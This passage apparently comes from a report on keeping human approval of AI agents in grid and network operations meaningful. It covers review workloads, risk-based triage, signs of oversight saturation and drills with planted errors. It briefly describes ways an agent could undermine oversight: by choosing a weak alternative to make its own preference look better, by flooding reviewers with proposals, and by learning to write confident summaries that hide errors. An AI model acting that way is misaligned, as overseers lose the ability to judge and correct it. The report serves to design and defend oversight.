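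A fresh set of plans every day threatened to overload operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it. Calculating the plans was also slow. TenneT therefore gave operators a fixed shortlist, which the tool tests against each day's forecast. Engineers revise the list less often, for example once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. Relatively simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10% to 20%. However, a fixed list may contain nothing suitable on an unusual day.

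The dashboard compares the plans in a table, with the highest load in each hour and the number of substations to switch. The table always includes the default plan, which leaves every substation undivided, so the operator can see how much the extra switching reduces the risk of overload. On one example day, the default plan would have left several hours at risk of overload after a failure, while switching two substations in the morning removed nearly all of that risk.

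The order of the screens also leads operators to make their own judgment before seeing the tool's suggestions, without an extra question. In the user study by Viebahn and colleagues, the three operators whose sessions were recorded looked at the default plan, found the overloaded hours and decided they had to act, all before opening the suggestions. Whether this protects them from bad suggestions is still untested.

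The right number of plans depends on the time available. Koster and colleagues propose a single plan for an emergency, a set of staggered plans for later the same day, and families of plans for different weather forecasts a day ahead. The capacity agent works within minutes, so its screen should probably show three options: its preferred move, one alternative and doing nothing. A language model that writes all three could make its preferred move look better by choosing a weak alternative, so conventional software should pick the runner-up by a published score, as GridOptions does.

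### Do the reviews fit into the shift?

All this works only if operators have time for it. The number of operators a company needs is

operators = (proposals per hour × minutes per review) / (60 × share of working time free for reviews)

Suppose the capacity agent makes 24 proposals an hour, each review takes five minutes, and operators can spend 30% of their time on reviews because they also handle alarms, phone calls and maintenance. The reviews take 120 minutes an hour and each operator has 18, so the company needs seven operators on shift. Two operators would have 36 minutes between them, enough to review seven of the 24 proposals.

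A company in this position may be tempted to let reviews get shorter. At 36 minutes for 24 proposals, each would get a minute and a half, and the approval step would exist mainly on paper. Sending fewer proposals to the operators is safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system which asks for more approvals can be less safe, since a person who has approved 300 harmless actions is likely to approve the harmful one as well. The share of errors that operators catch is

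share caught = share of errors sent to them × share of those they notice

In a hypothetical example, reviewers who check all 24 proposals notice only 30% of the errors. If software instead sends them the seven riskiest proposals, which contain 80% of the errors, and they notice 90% of those, they catch 72% of all errors. The result depends on how well the software picks out the risky proposals.

The 24 proposals might break down like this:

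| Proposals per hour | Treatment | Operator time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 routine moves between consumer services | a policy that an operator approved in advance; one move reviewed afterwards | 5 minutes |
| 6 moves that serve the same football match | one review of the whole group | 8 minutes |
| 4 moves that affect the ambulance or hospital slice | separate reviews | 20 minutes |

The total is 33 minutes, which just fits. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend reviewing related actions together, because people can judge them better as a unit. The operator must be able to remove a single move from the group, or they might approve one bad move along with five good ones.

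Hourly averages don't show short bursts of proposals. If 12 proposals that need separate reviews arrive within ten minutes, they require an hour of work, and two operators doing nothing else can review only four in that time. The company has to decide beforehand which proposals go first and what happens to the other eight. Under the requirement above, they expire and the conventional rules take over. A cap on how many proposals the agent may submit also helps against attacks designed to wear reviewers out, which the Singapore report warns about.

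If operators do not have time to review even the high-stakes proposals, the company needs more operators or a less active agent. It should not leave operators to decide mid-shift how to handle the excess. In 80 of the 290 reports on file-handling agents, users had switched off approval requests because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session.

### Warning signs in use

An approval step can stop working without any visible failure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and notes that it can begin long before anything goes wrong. The approval software already holds most of the data a company needs to detect it. The signs below come largely from Mitchell and colleagues, and each can have a harmless cause.

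| Sign | Possible harmless cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Operators approve nearly everything | the agent is nearly always right | the share of wrong proposals that a later audit finds |
| Reviews get faster while approvals stay level | operators have learned the routine | whether they still take longer over complex proposals |
| Nobody opens the detailed explanation | the first screen is sufficient | a drill in which only the details reveal the error |
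| Operators overrule the agent less and less | a new version is better | the same drill before and after the update |
| Operators ask for no more evidence when the stakes rise | the evidence is already on screen | a sample of high-stakes reviews, discussed with the operators |

If operators approve 99.5% of proposals and an audit finds that 3% were wrong, they have missed at least five of every six errors. The 80-word limit also sets a minimum review time. Most people need about 20 seconds to read 80 words, so an operator who approves in five seconds has not read the explanation.

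The Singapore report also cites Anthropic's measurements of agents in use, which suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. A company that counted only approvals would mistake some of its most attentive operators for careless ones, so it should count interruptions too.

Drills with planted errors give the most direct evidence. The company inserts a proposal it knows is wrong, such as one that takes capacity from the hospital slice based on a two-hour-old reading, and records whether the operator catches it. The software must block that proposal from being executed, and the drill should stop if a real incident begins. With one planted error per operator per week, a team of eight produces 32 results in four weeks. If the team normally catches 80%, it should catch about 26 of them. Catching only 16 would be a clear warning sign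 about the team, but four results give very little evidence about any one operator.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They also want operators to do the job regularly without the agent, to keep the skills they need to judge it. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people will adapt to whatever the company measures. An operator who knows the company counts opened explanations can open them all without reading them. The company should therefore agree the rules with its operators, report results by team, and keep those results out of pay and performance reviews.

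Operators' approvals can also make the agent worse, because suppliers often use customers' reactions to train their models. If tired operators approve smooth, confident summaries, training on those approvals could make the agent write more of them, which would make its errors even harder to spot. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk, not as something they have observed. A company can guard against it with a contract that lets the supplier train only on approvals that a later audit has confirmed.
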